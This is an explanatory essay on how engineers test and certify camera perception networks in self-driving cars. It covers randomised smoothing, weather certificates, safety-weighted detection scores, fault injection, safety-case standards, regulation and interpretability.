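A compiler can be proved correct because correctness has an exact definition: the translated program must behave as the original does. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a pedestrian. "A person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair, and it is unclear whether it covers a child on a scooter or a worker standing in a manhole. Even if engineers settled these cases one by one, they would still have to specify which sets of 150,528 pixel values show a pedestrian, in any clothes, posture and light. A rule that did this would itself be a pedestrian detector, so nobody would need to train a network.

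Learned perception has no full specification to test against, so developers use labelled images instead. The labels give the right answers for those images, but many different functions fit them, including some that rely on shortcuts. Reviewing the code doesn't help much, because the program that runs a network can be free of bugs while the network's weights encode a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. The usual measure of thorough testing, the share of a program's branches that the tests run, is also uninformative, because almost every image goes through the same multiplications.

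Engineers can specify a narrow requirement, that two nearly identical images should get the same label, and most formal guarantees for vision networks take this form. According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), verification has focused on such local properties, and the opacity of neural networks prevents global guarantees of correctness.

### Randomised smoothing

One way to obtain a local guarantee is to let a network vote on noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify the result, repeat this many times and report the most common class. Suppose that class A wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then the vote cannot change for any altered image within a distance

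R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for very large ones.

The guarantee holds because altering the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new distributions overlap. In the worst case, A's share of the vote falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an alteration of length 0.5 could reduce the share from 90% to 61%, and A would still win. If p_B = 0.1, the formula for R gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, the length at which A's share could drop to 50%.

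A distance of 0.64 is a very small change to an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.64/√150,528, or 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 0.42 of a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker could instead concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a distance of 1.0 would let an attacker change ten pixels by 80 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

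The noise also makes images harder to classify. The table shows the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to the stated distance.

| Distance | Accuracy without alteration | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
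| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Voting is also slow because the software cannot compute p_A exactly for a large network and has to estimate it from samples. At 30 frames a second, a thousand noisy copies per frame would require 30,000 runs of the network every second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a local linear approximation of the network and reports higher certified accuracy and certification nearly ten times as fast, but it certifies the same kind of small change.

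For faint adversarial changes to pixels, this guarantee is stronger than any finite set of tests. Fog changes an image far more. If it shifts every value by 0.1, or about 26 grey levels, the new image is 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39 from the original, about 60 times the certified distance in the example. Certifying a distance of 39 at the same p_A would require noise with a standard deviation of about 30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

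A certificate for a test image covers only slightly altered versions of that image, so it does not cover a new photograph of an overturned lorry. Engineers could compute a certificate for the new photograph, but if the network labels the lorry "building", the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the photograph will not change that wrong label.

### Certificates for weather and camera motion

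A more useful guarantee would cover the changes that a road produces. Ghalan and colleagues attempted this for steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each of many points along a route, they rendered a clear image and one with fog, night or low sun from exactly the same position, then defined every mixture of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

Only s varies, instead of thousands of separate pixels. The researchers then used bound propagation, which calculates the range of each unit's value from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if a pixel p lies between 0.2 and 0.4, a unit with value h = max(2p − 0.5, 0) lies between 0 and 0.3, and a steering output of 0.1 − 0.2h lies between 0.04 and 0.1. The calculated range always contains the true one but may be wider.

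The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. At 20 miles an hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds, so the researchers certified a network if its average error along the route could not exceed 0.84 degrees. On each of two roads, they tested one network trained in clear conditions and one trained in all four conditions.

On the highway, the certificates matched the simulated drives in every case. The network trained only on clear images was certified for fog but not for night or low sun, and the vehicle stayed in its lane in fog but left it at night and in low sun.

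The results for the second road, which has tighter corners, are harder to interpret. For the network trained in clear conditions, the error in fog was 0.69 of the limit at full strength but 1.01 at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence of failures that lie between test conditions. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the intermediate errors don't explain those departures. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. The network trained in all conditions got a certificate for low sun, but its car used all of the 0.67 metres.

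Mixing a clear image with a foggy one is also an imperfect way to model thinner fog. If fog lets through 5% of the light from a car 100 metres away, fog half as dense would let through 22%. An equal mixture of the two images keeps 52%, so distant objects stand out much more than they would in real fog that thin. The researchers tried a physical formula for fog, but their network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog.

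Other groups have extended certificates to different kinds of image change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) presents a method for bounding how pixel values change as the camera moves in three dimensions, and reports systematic weaknesses in standard benchmark networks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) covers brightness, contrast and added objects for a network that locates points on an aeroplane.

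Size is the main obstacle to certifying a car's detector. The steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues have between 5,152 and 101,888 units and do not detect objects. The object-detection test described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a cut-down detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels, which contain about a nineteenth as many values as a 224 by 224 image. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification does not yet extend to large detectors and datasets.

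### Counting the misses that matter

Most evidence about a large detector therefore has to come from tests, and the usual scores ignore how dangerous each miss is. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a score that weights each missed object by its criticality, or how urgently the car needs to detect it, and by the severity of a collision. For a vehicle t seconds from a collision,

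criticality = 1 / (1 + exp(3 · (t − 2.5)))

which gives 0.95 at 1.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. A pedestrian near the car gets 1. Severity comes from statistical models of real crashes. For a 40-year-old pedestrian struck at 50 kilometres an hour, the model predicts an 80% chance of death or serious injury, which converts to a severity of 0.64. If c is an object's criticality and w is c times severity for a missed object and 0 for a detected one, then

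object score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

with the worst miss first, so that many easy detections cannot hide it. Imagine a street with this pedestrian close to the car and nine parked cars in the distance, each with a criticality of 0.01. A detector that misses one parked car scores above 0.97, while one that misses the pedestrian scores 0.36. Both found nine objects out of ten.

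The full metric also covers lane detection. Gamerdinger and colleagues applied it to 159 simulated crash scenarios. The average F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, was 0.974 for objects, but the average safety score was only 0.552. In one scenario, an undetected car approached from the left until it hit the test vehicle. F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The researchers generated the detections with statistical sensor models instead of a trained network, so these figures illustrate the metric and don't measure the performance of any real detector.

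Such weighting can change which detector looks better. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a forerunner that the group first presented in 2020. On recordings from a real car, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 versus 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 versus 0.48).

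These scores depend on rules for deciding which objects are critical, and the rules can fail for pedestrians. In the 2025 metric, a person walking at normal speed gets full criticality only within about 5 or 6 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than half a second. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) widens the zone, so that anyone on the road within twice the car's braking distance counts as critical. In simulated scenes, the new rule identified 45% of the pedestrians labelled critical, compared with 3% for a common rule based on time to collision, which excludes anyone not already on a collision course. More than half of the critical pedestrians would still get too little weight under the new rule. The labels come from other rules, not from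 crashes, so a different definition of "critical" would give different percentages.

### Giving the planner false information

Engineers can find out which errors are dangerous by inserting them into a driving system and counting the crashes, a method called fault injection. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the list of objects that reaches the planner, so the test doesn't depend on the sensor or network that produced the list. Their simulated car had to find a gap and cross a street where five other vehicles had right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them.

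| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated by a misaligned camera | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (could be chance) |

About 1% of the runs without added errors ended in a collision, so the figure for missed vehicles corresponds to a risk of 5 or 6%. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no clear difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. These details are more useful to an engineer than the ranking because they could be turned into requirements for the perception system, such as a maximum delay.

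Those requirements would apply only to similar situations. The experiment used one intersection and a simplified planner, with no pedestrians and no traffic behind the car. The lack of following traffic probably makes phantom vehicles look less dangerous than they are, since braking suddenly for a vehicle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that added errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. This result is less convincing, because the distance fell by 1.62 metres when errors had a 1% chance, nearly as much as the 1.77 metres at a 50% chance. In half of the 1% conditions, the software made one random draw per run, so about 99 runs in 100 had no added error. Some other difference between the two sets of runs may have affected the distances. The collision results fit the expected pattern better, since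 the odds of a collision showed no clear increase at 1% or 5% but were 8.5 times as high at 50%.

### Building a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so companies combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards guide this work. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. Ghalan and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers can list the ways a component may fail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a network missing a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole.

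For a camera network that detects pedestrians, the argument might run as follows:

1. The company limits its claim to mapped city streets, by day, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and sets a target of at most one pedestrian injury from perception errors per 100 million kilometres.
2. It assumes that the car has to respond to one pedestrian per kilometre, and that lidar, radar and other safeguards prevent injury in 99 of every 100 cases where the camera network fails. The network may then fail in one encounter per million.
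3. Following ISO 21448, engineers search for conditions that trigger failures, such as low sun or unusual clothing. They test each one, change the system or restrict its use, and estimate how many unknown triggers remain.
4. Following ISO/PAS 8800, they set requirements for the training and test data, such as enough wheelchair users, and record how they met them.
5. Following UL 4600, they assemble the argument for the whole vehicle, list the ways it could be wrong, submit it to independent assessors and monitor its assumptions after release.

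To support a claim of one failure per million encounters with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3 million independent, representative encounters without a failure. The assumption that the other safeguards work in 99 of 100 cases is just as important, but camera and lidar detectors tend to miss the same objects. If the safeguards worked in only 90 of 100 cases, the network would have to fail a tenth as often to meet the same target. The standards require engineers to justify these figures but don't supply them. A run-time monitor can also support the safety argument if it recognises poor visibility early enough.

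### What the law requires

A standard binds a company only where a law or contract refers to it. Governments differ on how much they check before a vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls like those of Waymo's fleet in 2026. States can also require permits, which let California bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that November.

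European Union rules adopted in 2022 require fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale. The manufacturer must submit its safety analysis and test results, which authorities can check with their own tests. The rules suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but this is only indicative and applies to the whole driving system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be authorised and to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

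These rules cover how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk. They don't set a maximum error rate for a camera network or require anyone to explain its features. A regulator can therefore approve or recall a vehicle without finding out what its network has learned.

### Interpretability as evidence

Research on learned features could still contribute to a safety case, most obviously by revealing a shortcut before it causes an injury. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians on marked crossings but only 700 of 1,000 elsewhere. Engineers can't tell from these figures alone whether the difference comes from the stripes or from better lighting at crossings. If they find a feature that responds to stripes, they can ablate it. If the detector then finds 720 pedestrians on crossings and still 700 elsewhere, the stripes accounted for about 230 detections. The engineers then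 know what to change in the training data, and after retraining they can check whether the detector still relies on stripes.

Interpretability can also confirm that a detector uses the evidence it should. Blocking long-range attention in DINOv2 tested whether the model used distant parts of an image, and engineers could similarly remove a pedestrian detector's object-boundary features. If detection then failed for people in unfamiliar clothes, while removing other features of similar strength did little harm, engineers would have some reason to expect the intact detector to work for clothes that no test included. How a feature works can also suggest where to test. For example, a detector that relied on boundaries between sharp and blurred regions, as some AlexNet units do, would need extra tests on scenes with sharp backgrounds.

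The objection to examining a network's features is that it doesn't give an error rate. If a detector finds every pedestrian in a random sample of 3,000, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 under the same conditions. Examining 3,000 features doesn't support a similar claim, because the number of pedestrians missed depends on how often the detector encounters scenes where those features fail. Explanations of features are also incomplete, even for the well-studied curve detectors. Finding one shortcut doesn't rule out others, and a feature that a network uses on the images researchers examined may not affect its decision on the next image.

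Interpretability could help bound a detector's error rate if it showed exactly when the detector fails. For example, if a network missed pedestrians only when their contrast with the background was below 5%, engineers could measure how often contrast falls that low on the road and use the result as an upper limit on the miss rate. But showing that the network never misses a pedestrian at or above 5% contrast would require a proof covering every possible image of one, and engineers have no specification of that set.
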